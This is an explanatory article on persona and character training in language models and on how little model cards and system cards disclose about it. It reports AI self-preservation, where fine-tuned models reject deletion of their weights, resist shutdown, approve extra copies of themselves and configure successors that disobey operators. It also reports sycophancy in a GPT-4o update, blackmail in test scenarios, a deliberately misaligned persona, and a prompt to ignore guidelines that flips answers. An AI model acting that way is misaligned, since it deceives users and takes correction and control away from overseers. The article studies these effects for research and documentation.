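# Recording persona and character training in model cards, system cards and reproducibility checklists

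## How assistants are given a character, and which documents could record it

In character training, a language model's developers deliberately shape the assistant's personality, including its manner, its stated values and the way it describes itself. The character that an assistant presents by default is its persona. Model psychology studies these traits empirically, through questionnaires, choice experiments and self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about its own states or nature. Much of what these studies find results from training, but most of the people who run them did not do the training, so they depend on what the developer recorded and published about it.

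### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text (books, news, code, forum threads), adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a given passage continues. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it, so a base model can already continue a speech in the style of its speaker or a forum thread in the style of its regulars. At this stage it can imitate many characters but has no fixed character of its own.

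Post-training follows pretraining and usually combines three techniques. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model on text prediction, but uses example conversations so that the model learns to imitate the assistant's side. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts probability from the worse answer towards the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, a second model fitted to human ratings, or a language model given a list of rules.

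"SFT, then preferences, then RL" is a teaching order. Developers do not all follow it, and they repeat and mix the stages, so a particular model's real history may look quite different. According to notes on post-training recipes from 2026 in Interconnects, the newsletter of post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, the recipes had changed more in the last year than in the previous three. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights from any point in this process.

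Post-training uses a chat template, a fixed pattern of role names and markers that turns a conversation into one long text. One marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's, and the model continues the text from there. Without the template, the model may not respond as the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only the words of a request for a poem about cats, it continued as if the request were part of a programming notebook file and produced several lines of metadata.

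The system prompt is ordinary text at the start of the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model's developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, writes it and can use it to give the assistant a name, a tone or an entire role without changing the weights. The weights, the template and the system prompt therefore all shape a commercial assistant's answer, and a user cannot tell from the answer alone which of them supplied the character.

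How post-training turns a base model's many voices into one assistant is still an open theoretical question. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. That would explain why training on insecure code can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations, and why the effect disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. It also fits an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Other evidence fits less well. When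 asked to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88% of the time wrote the outcome that led to a task it prefers, and 1% of the time wrote the other outcome. Its base model typically split about evenly across many variants of the test, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text written as the user. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. If it is even roughly right, documents that describe an AI system can shape a persona just as demonstrations can, so a record of how the persona was formed needs to start before post-training.

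### Character training, step by step

A user who wants a different personality can ask for one in the prompt. A researcher with access to the weights can also steer the model's internal activations while it runs. Character training changes the weights. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks the three methods in that order of effect and effort. His *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training as the usual post-training methods with a narrower target, and says much of the work is controlling the exact language in the training data.

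One of the few accounts from inside a company is an interview with Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. As Lambert reproduces it, the procedure starts with a list of traits. The model writes questions users might ask that are relevant to a trait, writes several answers, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. The ranking becomes training data, which includes no human examples. Askell called this a variant of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a model criticizes, revises and compares answers against written principles.

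Outsiders could not repeat that procedure from an interview. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they call the first open implementation, with code, data and trained weights. (Lambert is one of the four authors, and another, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic.) They started from the instruction-tuned releases of three small models with public weights: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. None was strictly a base model, since each had already been through its developer's own post-training.

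Each model received 11 personas in turn: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to the good of humanity), loving, and misaligned (hiding malice in helpful-sounding advice).

The team wrote a constitution by hand for each persona, with about ten statements in the first person. The constitution for the humorous persona includes a willingness to tease gently as long as the teasing stays respectful. The team refined the wording after seeing how early trained versions behaved.

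The team next generated synthetic comparisons. They wrote several user prompts for every statement in a constitution, used a larger model to generate more, and added a public set of general prompts. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt and an instruction to embody it. The student, the model being trained, answered the same prompt without either. The team then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, using the teacher's answer as the better of each pair. After this stage, the student shows the character without the constitution in its prompt.

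The last stage used introspective dialogue, which was meant to make the model fill in details of the character that do not fit in ten sentences. The half-trained model answered ten reflective prompts a thousand times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself in the same persona. The model was then trained on these 12,000 transcripts in one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Some transcripts are odd. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it had eight guiding principles.

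Both training stages produced adapters, small sets of weights added to the original model. The team merged the two adapters for each combination of model and persona and released the merged adapters and all the training data, with access controls on the riskier personas.

To measure what had changed, they built a test of revealed preference. A system prompt offers the model two traits from a list of about 150 single words, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and tells it to adopt one for the conversation without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user's request, and a judge model decides which trait it chose. From 25,000 such answers, the team calculated an Elo score for each trait. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a trait gains points each time it is chosen over another, and more when the other trait is highly rated. The team then compared each trait's score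 before and after character training.

Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports, though they would have taken less work, because earlier work had found only a weak correlation between a model's account of its personality and the way people perceive it, and because a persona in the prompt changes a model's self-reports much more than its behaviour. Their introspection stage would also have made questionnaire answers harder to interpret. A model just trained on 10,000 descriptions of itself can be expected to describe itself fluently, and that fluency would be weak evidence of how it acts.

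Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, so the models had moved towards one character. The training also suppressed opposing traits that no constitution mentioned. In a separate test, a classifier tried to recognize the persona from the model's text after the model was told to drop any role-play. Personas set only by a system prompt often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant. Those produced by activation steering held up on two models but failed on Qwen, and the trained personas lasted best on average. The introspection stage contributed to that. When the untouched original model had written the first answer and the trained one had to continue, adding this stage to training on the comparisons raised the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from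 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

The Elo scores warrant caution because GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher that demonstrated the personas and the judge that recognized them. The team acknowledges that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity. All three models are also small by current standards.

In the measurements taken before character training, Qwen leaned methodical and formal and Llama colloquial, while Gemma favoured *excitable* and *enthusiastic* and, under one version of the prompt, ranked *anxious* highest. These differences came from pretraining or from post-training at the three companies, and the experiment cannot show which. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, adds that Qwen's existing personality was harder to train away than that of Llama or Gemma. So even the most open account of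 character training lacks a record of which earlier training stage and data produced the character the models already had.

### Character that nobody aimed at

Persona-relevant training is any training, deliberate or incidental, that changes how a model describes itself or what character it shows. It includes character training, but other training also shapes a persona.

The simplest source of a model's character is ordinary instruction data. In a dataset meant to teach a model to answer questions, some of the answers also state what the speaker is. According to Lambert, early character training amounted to going through datasets and deleting "As an AI language model..." by hand. If a model denies having feelings or names the wrong company as its maker, it may have learned to do so from sentences that nobody removed.

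Rewards can do the same thing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the RL reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's own outputs then went back into its supervised fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still had the habit, because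 its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

Nobody would have predicted this from a description of GPT-5.5's intended character. Explaining it required reward scores, training outputs and fine-tuning data that only OpenAI has, so outsiders must take the analysis on trust. A more consequential case came in April 2025, when an update tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o flatter people absurdly. Lambert recounts that OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery and that the company withdrew the update within days.

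Lambert goes further and hypothesizes that in a really good model all data work becomes character training to some degree, because every small choice affects how the model presents itself, though this may be an overstatement. Whether a trait is deliberate or incidental depends on what the developer intended, but a study of the finished model measures effects, so for that purpose the goblins are as much a part of the persona as any trait in a constitution. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, likewise describes the default persona as the joint product of curated conversations, human feedback and training against a written specification.

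### The public record so far

Lambert's *Character training*, published in Interconnects in February 2025, describes how little of this was public. OpenAI had just changed GPT-4o, and the assistant had become more cheerful, used more emoji and brought up past conversations more readily. The company had also updated its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, but the update gave the intended direction without describing the new model. Lambert called the effect of the change "almost entirely undocumented" and suggested three possible reasons, which could all be true. OpenAI might see that users preferred the new version but be unable to reduce the difference to a few measurable traits. It might think documentation isn't worth the time when the field moves so fast. Or it might fear that details would make the character easy to copy.

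How to get better records depends on which of these guesses is right. A company that cannot measure a change of character can still list the training it did, and a company short of time can fill in a short form. Fear of imitation is harder to address, because the details that make a record useful may also be the ones others could copy.

The record has improved since then, and not only through *Open Character Training*. The fullest description of a production pipeline so far comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three steps: training on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs, then supervised fine-tuning on model answers to difficult questions, then RL in varied settings. In one set of experiments, the documents and stories cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a test scenario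 from 65% to 19%. They applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. They also found that after this training a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference, which bears directly on self-reports, was still present in Opus 4.5. The paper describes the method in some detail, but the quantities of text it gives come from experiments, mostly on smaller models, so readers learn much less about how much of this training any released Claude received.

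The amount of training and the choice of starting model seem to matter. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma began to improve only after about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of character training, and Qwen responded more weakly. In the same paper, constitutions that described who the model is worked better than rules for particular situations. Other researchers have trained the character at different stages. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses synthetic documents and fine-tuning, followed by 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a Claude model scores answers against the constitution. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trains the character during pretraining, using a constitution of 35 articles, and then gives every version the same fine-tuning so that any difference between them must come from pretraining.

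Academic projects can also publish nearly everything. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes with its four constitutions, the scripts that generated the training data, the training code and settings, and the commands to run them in order. It does not include the trained weights, but a reader could regenerate them. Among developers of general-purpose models, Ai2, a non-profit institute, comes closest to this. It publishes preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its Olmo models.

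Nothing like this exists for the assistants most people use. Lambert still considered character training "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026", though his complaint had shifted somewhat. Several companies now publish what they want their models to be like. But as Lambert says in his lecture, outsiders cannot see how much effort a company spends on making the model match, and two companies with equally good documents could differ enormously in that effort.

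Four kinds of document might hold the missing facts about how a model got its character. A model card is a short structured description of a model's purpose, training, evaluation and limits. A system card is the longer report that a frontier developer publishes with a release, mostly on safety evaluations. A behaviour specification is the developer's own account of how the model should behave, such as the Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the text itself plays a part in training. Reproducibility checklists are questions that conferences and journals make authors answer about how others could check or repeat their work, so they apply to people who study a model as well as to those who build one.

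## Which training facts change what a study can conclude

Whether model cards and the other documents record enough about training depends on what researchers need to know when they study the finished model. Developers could list thousands of details, but most would make no difference to a psychologist. A reasonable way to find the ones that do is to look at experiments where the researchers knew something about the training that outsiders usually don't, and ask what they would have got wrong without it. Only a few such experiments exist, most of them from 2026, and they rely largely on models with public weights.

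### The history of one phrase

When users ask about their feelings, many chatbots begin with "As an AI language model" and then deny having any. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced this formula through the training of two model families.

Šekrst chose model families whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a text collection that dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on later text that does contain such transcripts, and also released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Šekrst tested 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with one billion. She then tested three later versions of OLMo 2. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the second had also gone through preference optimization, and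 the third, the released assistant, had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Šekrst's test has 40 items. Twelve measure the probabilities a model gives to the next word, for instance after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Ten put a statement such as "I am conscious" in five settings: a plain question, a story about a chatbot, a query about what produced the quoted statement, a third-person report of the model's reply, and a question asked right after an assertion that the system has no inner life. Another ten compare the probability of matched sentences like "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". The last eight are ordinary requests to an assistant, which only the post-trained versions received. Šekrst fixed the items before the main runs and collected about 90,000 continuations.

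She also counted phrases in four bodies of text: the Pile, Ai2's pretraining collection Dolma, the instruction mixture (the example conversations for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning) and the preference data. In the Pile's 383 billion tokens, "as an AI language model" does not occur once. Dolma has 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens and the instruction mixture has 2,664. Multiplying each rate by the size of the corpus gives the number of occurrences:

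- Dolma: 0.28 per billion × 2,605 billion tokens ≈ 729
- Instruction mixture: 2,664 per billion × 0.652 billion tokens ≈ 1,737

(Šekrst's exact count for Dolma is 742. The difference comes from rounding the rate.) The phrase appears only a little more than twice as many times in the instruction mixture as in Dolma, but its density is about 9,500 times higher because the mixture is about 4,000 times smaller. A developer who reported only these counts would leave out nearly all of the difference in density.

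OLMo 2 did not pick up the chatbot formula "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" during pretraining, though Šekrst had expected it to because the web was by then full of chatbots' answers. She compared six words as completions of "As an AI language model, I don't have", including "feelings", "opinions" and "access". After four trillion tokens of pretraining, "access" had a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013. The model was in effect completing an ordinary English sentence, and people write that they don't have access far more often than that they don't have feelings. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25, nearly 200 times its earlier value and about the same as that of "access".

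Pretraining still contributed to the AI persona. The OLMo 2 base model wrote in the first person as an AI in 765 of 40,000 continuations, and 74% of these came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. Pythia did so in 62 of 42,500, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The later pretraining data apparently gave OLMo 2 a character it could depict, and fine-tuning made that character the default speaker. This fits the persona selection model but doesn't test it.

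The trace is observational because Šekrst ran existing checkpoints and did not retrain OLMo 2 on a mixture without the phrase. Apart from the phrase's density, the instruction mixture also differs from Dolma in that OLMo 2 was trained on it later and the phrase appears in the assistant's own turn. Either difference could explain part of the effect.

Phrase counts don't explain every change either. Before post-training, OLMo 2 assigned slightly higher probability, on average, to sentences like "I feel anxious today" than to matched sentences about someone else. After fine-tuning, the order reversed. First-person statements are also relatively rarer in the instruction mixture than in Dolma, which could explain the reversal. But in the seven sets of sentences Šekrst could check, the changes in frequency did not track the changes in the model's probabilities, and she draws no conclusion from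 so few sets.

### What each stage did, and what the template changed

Šekrst ran the post-trained versions twice, once inside their chat template and once on raw text, the format base models use. The table gives percentages of continuations. "Plain question" covers ten questions: eight about inner life, such as whether the model is conscious or afraid of shutdown, and two controls on other subjects.

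| | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to itself as an AI, with template | – | 31.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| Refers to itself as an AI, raw text | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Affirms on a plain question, with template | – | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Affirms on a plain question, raw text | 30.0 | 27.2 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| Denies on a plain question, with template | – | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
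| Denies on a plain question, raw text | 41.2 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Denies after being told it has no inner life, with template | – | 96.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Denies after being told it has no inner life, raw text | 53.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 |

With the template, fine-tuning and preference optimization had different effects. Fine-tuning taught the model to speak as an AI but only slightly reduced how often it affirmed an inner life. Preference optimization cut those affirmations by half but barely changed the model's vocabulary. Comparing only the base model with the released assistant would have combined the two effects, with no way to separate them afterwards.

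Most of the trained character disappears without the template. The released assistant refers to itself as an AI in 5.2% of continuations instead of 33.8%, and preference optimization seems to have barely changed the affirmations (27.2% before, 26.0% after). Two researchers could therefore measure the same weights correctly and report opposite findings about preference optimization if only one of them used the template.

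Šekrst cautions that raw text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on conversations, so the drop shows how much the format could matter but doesn't isolate the effect of training. The jump in the probability of "feelings" also appears on raw text, which shows that training did change the weights. The template determines how much of that change appears in open answers.

Wording had effects of a similar size. When asked "Are you conscious?", the released assistant denied it in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. The later training stages made the model more likely to follow that instruction and say yes, since it had done so in only 3 of 25 answers after fine-tuning alone. They also made it more reserved on the plain question. With 25 answers each, these rates are uncertain, but their confidence intervals don't overlap. When asked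 for a diary entry as itself, the assistant described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the stage-by-stage results come from a single OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters. The pretraining rates for that model are approximate because Dolma version 1.7 stands in for the text it was trained on. The labels come from simple word patterns that count nearly any "no" as a denial, so Šekrst compares the base model's figures across settings and does not interpret their absolute level. It is unknown how far the findings apply to a commercial assistant with much more post-training, and she says each family of models would need its own trace.

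### When a self-report is evidence

Šekrst's larger question is when a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it states. Drawing on the philosophy of testimony, she argues that a self-report is evidence only if it is about the system that produced it and the state it describes helped produce it. When someone says that it is raining, for example, listeners learn about the weather because the weather is part of the reason the person spoke. They would learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of the same sentence made last year.

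From this she derives an admissibility condition. The term comes from the courts, where a judge decides whether a statement may enter the record before anyone weighs it. She considers a model's report about its inner states admissible only if it meets three requirements: frame invariance, self-specificity and provenance. Frame invariance means the content of the report stays the same when the question is reworded, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer. Self-specificity means "I" refers to that system under all these wordings.

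A report can meet the provenance requirement in two ways. In the first, its wording was available in the training text, but no stage of training made it the default answer in the speaker's turn. In the second, the report demonstrably depends on an internal state. To show this dependence, researchers have to identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and show that changing the state while keeping the prompt fixed changes the report. All three requirements are necessary, but Šekrst doesn't claim that they are jointly sufficient.

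None of the reports in Šekrst's study passes. Base models satisfy provenance in the first way, because nothing made their wording a default, but their "I" doesn't reliably refer to the model and their answers change with the setting. The trained assistant fails on frame invariance and provenance, and Šekrst leaves open whether its "I" refers to the deployed system. Its denials of consciousness fail for the same reasons as its affirmations. On her account, a developer who quotes a model's trained denial in a system card is reporting what the instruction mixture trained the model to say.

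Šekrst argues that human reports satisfy provenance in the second way, even though people learn from others how to talk about feelings. Reports of pain vary with the strength of the stimulus, and reports of seeing diverge from actual visual ability in characteristic ways after brain damage. She finds a partial precedent among machines in an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Under favourable conditions it did so about 20% of the time. Experiments that steer a model along a direction computed from the difference between affirming and denying answers don't qualify, because the direction was built from the reports it is supposed to explain.

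Frame invariance would be a weak test without a record of the model's training, because a developer could train a model to give one answer under every wording, and an outsider who saw the steady self-description couldn't tell that it was a training target. Expressions of uncertainty are also hard to interpret without that record. Under its constitution, Claude is meant to treat its own consciousness as an open question. Nobody trained OLMo 2's released assistant to hedge on this subject, and it did so in only 12 of 1,250 continuations. If a researcher finds that Claude hedges and OLMo 2 doesn't, the most likely explanation is a difference between their governing texts, which the researcher can recognize only by knowing those texts.

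### Why an average cannot replace disclosure

If post-training had much the same effect on every model, outsiders might not need a developer's records, because they could measure the effect on open models and assume it for closed ones. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to test this idea.

In an earlier study, Plisiecki and other co-authors gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires written for humans. The models differed mainly in how far they presented themselves as having experiences, a dimension the researchers called the Pinocchio Axis. The new theory splits this axis into two effects of training. Persona installation gives a model a warm and contented inner life that it is allowed to describe. Attribution gating keeps it from claiming experiences that might seem unsafe, such as panic, shame or a wish for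 power, although it still readily attributes them to people.

Plisiecki and colleagues built the Pinocchio Inventory to measure the two effects, with 24 items for each. Scale A covers the gated claims, such as "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me", and a low score means that the model rarely makes such claims about itself. Scale B covers the permitted inner life, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy". Both scales run from 0 to 1. The team gave the inventory to 206 open-weight models from 11 organizations, and 183 of the models gave enough valid answers to be scored. The team could compare a base version with a post-trained one for 67 models.

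Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average change was positive in every organization. Scale A rose by only 0.04 on average, but individual models rose by as much as 0.41 or fell by as much as 0.39, and the average change was positive in just 7 of the 11 organizations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had one of the largest changes, falling from 0.47 as a base model to 0.08 as an assistant. A model of similar size from the previous Qwen generation rose from 0.35 to 0.42.

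The average shift of 0.04 is small because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so it describes hardly any individual model. Suppose a researcher had only the Qwen3.5 assistant, which scores 0.08, and used the average to estimate the base model's score. The estimate would be 0.04, but the true score was 0.47. The researcher would conclude that the model had never been inclined to claim distress, when in fact post-training had removed most of that inclination. An average for Alibaba alone would not help either, because two neighbouring generations of its models shifted in opposite directions. Only an account of what the developer did to that model would give the researcher the missing information. For scale B, the average is a reasonable guess, so disclosure matters less.

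Part of the spread on scale A is measurement error. The items are less consistent with each other in base models than in post-trained ones, and each model answered each item only once. A fall of 0.39 on an average of 24 items is probably too large to be chance, but many of the smaller changes may be. The prompt format also changed with the training stage. Assistants nearly always answered through their own template or a hosted chat service, while base models received raw text and could only output a number from the scale. In a pilot, a base model inside a chat template gave about 5% usable answers. Šekrst's results with and without the template suggest that training alone may not explain every difference.

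When a developer doesn't record how a model was post-trained, readers can easily mistake the effects of that training for effects of model size. Larger assistant models scored lower on scale A (a correlation of −0.42), but among base models size and score were almost unrelated (+0.11). Post-training therefore seems to differ with model size, and Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may set stricter limits for their most capable models. They did not predict this pattern and want to see it repeated. Developers know whether they set such limits and could answer that part of the question in a sentence.

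For Ai2's models, whose training stages are public, the large changes on scale A came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages refined them. This agrees with Šekrst's result on the importance of fine-tuning data, but both results come from Ai2's models, so they are evidence about only one developer's methods.

### Two points in a longer history

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) asked when human-like traits emerge during training. They compared six base models of up to eight billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation, 27 times under different prompts and sampling settings.

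The tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from one run to the next on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. The size of this drop is unclear, because the paper gives 40 to 45% in its introduction and 60 to 66% in a figure caption. The relationships between traits were also more like those in people. In the tuned models, self-regulation was associated with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, as it is in people, while the base models showed only part of this pattern.

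The study measured the base and released models, so it supports the claim that something in between made the questionnaire answers steadier, but it can't show which training stage did. Han and colleagues group supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning as "instructional alignment", and for most of the six models they had little choice. Šekrst's results for OLMo 2 suggest that such a grouping can hide a lot about the individual stages.

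Han and colleagues also warn that consistent self-descriptions don't show that a model has a consistent character. They gave 12 tuned models tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model drops its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees. They then checked whether the models' self-described traits predicted behaviour as they do in people. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, against 50% by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how readily it gave in to the user. One large model, Qwen3 235B, did better than chance. The study left out reasoning models, so its results may not apply to current assistants.

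A reader who wants to know whether a questionnaire score merely echoes trained self-descriptions has to know whether the training data contained any.

### Training only what "I" refers to

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that training a model to describe itself can affect more than what it says about itself, so this training matters even to researchers who never ask a model about itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models only on statements about what the word "I" refers to, then looked for changes elsewhere.

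Hao and Ho used five answers to the question of what a model is: its file of weights, the process now running, its whole model family, its objective, or its preferences. For each answer, they generated 1,200 short dialogues explaining what counts as the same self, which changes would produce a different individual, and when the self ends. A second model checked that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness. They then fine-tuned five open-weight models on each set, producing 25 variants.

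In one test, a maintainer proposes to permanently end something a model can learn to identify with, such as by deleting every copy of its weights, and the scenario rules out any effect on performance or cost. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the deletion 45 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the objective. Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the proposal concerned something the model had not learned to identify with, so there was no general rise in resistance.

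Training also changed other choices. Models trained to identify with their weights, which can exist in several places at once, approved shutdown more often when an identical copy would take over (74%, up from 47% before training) and less often when the replacement was an unrelated system (18%, down from 58%). Before training, models approved a useless extra copy of themselves in 15% of answers. After training on the four self-conceptions that allow more than one instance, they did so in 42% to 53%. When configuring a successor, untrained models made it follow the human operator in 96% of answers. Models trained to identify with their model family, objective or preferences did so in fewer than half, and about as often trained the successor as their own continuation.

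The models only chose among labelled options in written scenarios, and another language model extracted their choices. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, with small adapters. The dialogues may also have been less neutral than expected after filtering, because each set stated when the model "ends", and most human writing treats one's own end as something to avoid. Even so, 72 of the 75 comparisons between a variant and its starting model went in the predicted direction.

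Two differences in method may explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who changed self-descriptions and saw little change in behaviour. Han and colleagues used the prompt, while Hao and Ho changed the weights. The outcome measures also differ, because choosing an option in a scenario about one's own deletion is much closer to a self-report than playing a card game is.

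Someone who received the weights variant without its training history would see a model that objects to its own deletion, and might well conclude that a drive for self-preservation had emerged from scale or from the pursuit of goals. The fine-tuning data contains no refusals of deletion, but it does describe what the model is. A disclosure that covered only trained preferences and values would omit this.

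Hao and Ho call their starting points "base models", but at least two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, are released assistants that had already been through full post-training. Like *Open Character Training*, the experiment therefore can't show what the same training would do to a model without an earlier persona.

### Can behaviour be studied without its origin?

A researcher who only wants to describe a model doesn't need most of these facts. OLMo 2's released assistant nearly always denied being conscious when asked plainly, and knowing this helps predict its answers under the same conditions, whatever produced the denials. Such descriptions can also be quite reliable. Plisiecki and colleagues tested 41 models eight months after the earlier study and, without using any information about training, found a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new scores on both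 scales.

Even a description needs some facts, though, because it holds for a particular checkpoint, prompt and template. The OLMo 2 table shows roughly how much an answer can change when one of them changes. Nine of the 50 models from the earlier study were no longer available eight months later, so nobody could repeat the test on them.

Causal claims are harder to support. A study might claim that larger models deny distress because of their size, that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a personality coherent, or that a model resists deletion because it is capable enough to value its survival. In each case, the training data could explain the result instead. The finished model would give the same answers under either explanation, so more questionnaires won't help. A comparison between training stages, or a record of what each stage contained, would help distinguish the explanations.

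The same goes for treating a self-report as evidence of an inner state, although here the objection has a point, which Šekrst partly grants. Knowing where a sentence came from doesn't show that no inner state contributed to it. Šekrst concludes only that nobody has yet shown such a contribution for the systems she studied, and that whoever cites the report has to show it. A training record isn't strictly necessary for this, because a researcher with access to the weights could intervene on an independently identified state and show that a report depends on it. But outsiders who study a closed assistant have neither the weights nor the record, so at present they can describe what it says about itself but can't say much about why.

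### The facts a study needs

Seven kinds of fact made a difference in these experiments:

1. **The stages of training, in order, and the model they started from.** In OLMo 2, one stage taught the model to speak as an AI and another halved its claims to an inner life. The starting model needs an exact name, because researchers use "base model" for released assistants too.

2. **The governing text.** This means any constitution, specification or rating instruction that shaped the training, in the version the developer used. Without it, a reader can't tell trained uncertainty about consciousness from uncertainty that arose in some other way.

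3. **Trained answers about the self.** The record should cover what the developer taught the model to answer, or removed from its data, about consciousness, feelings, shutdown and the meaning of "I". In Hao and Ho's experiment, 1,200 dialogues that contained no preferences were enough to change a model's choices about deletion and copying.

4. **The source and density of the relevant data.** Who or what wrote it, at which stage the model saw it, and how often it occurs per billion tokens all matter, since similar raw counts can go with a 9,500-fold difference in density. For preference data, the record should also say whether a phrase stands in the preferred or the rejected answers. Šekrst's counts cover both together, so they can't show which way the training pushed.

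5. **The system prompt and chat template.** Without its template, OLMo 2's assistant referred to itself as an AI about one sixth as often.

6. **The identity of the checkpoint.** A product name is too coarse if the weights behind it can change. Even with public models this takes care: a naming convention nearly led Šekrst to put eight OLMo 2 checkpoints at the wrong point in training.

7. **Access to earlier checkpoints.** A written record answers the questions its author thought of. Šekrst's prediction about pretraining was reasonable and wrong, and she found that out by running the base model and the later stages herself.

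## What model cards and system cards say about character training

Most of these seven facts are missing from the documents that developers publish with their models, or appear there only in outline. One reason is secrecy. Another is that the usual templates have fields for training data, test results and risks but none for a persona, so a developer can fill in every field and still leave out how the assistant got its character.

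### The standard template

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when few models had a character to document. Researchers still treat their template as the standard. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built software that sorts the contents of existing cards into its sections. They added only two sections, "How to Use" and "Memory and Hardware Requirements", both from their own earlier study.

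A more detailed form is Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, from the documentation of the site where many developers share their models. It has several fields where an author could mention a persona:

- The model description takes the architecture, the version, the creators and general information about training.
- An optional field links to the model that the author fine-tuned.
- The training data field takes one or two sentences, ideally with a link to a separate card for the dataset.
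- The section on bias, risks and limitations takes known problems, so an author could warn there that the model flatters its users.
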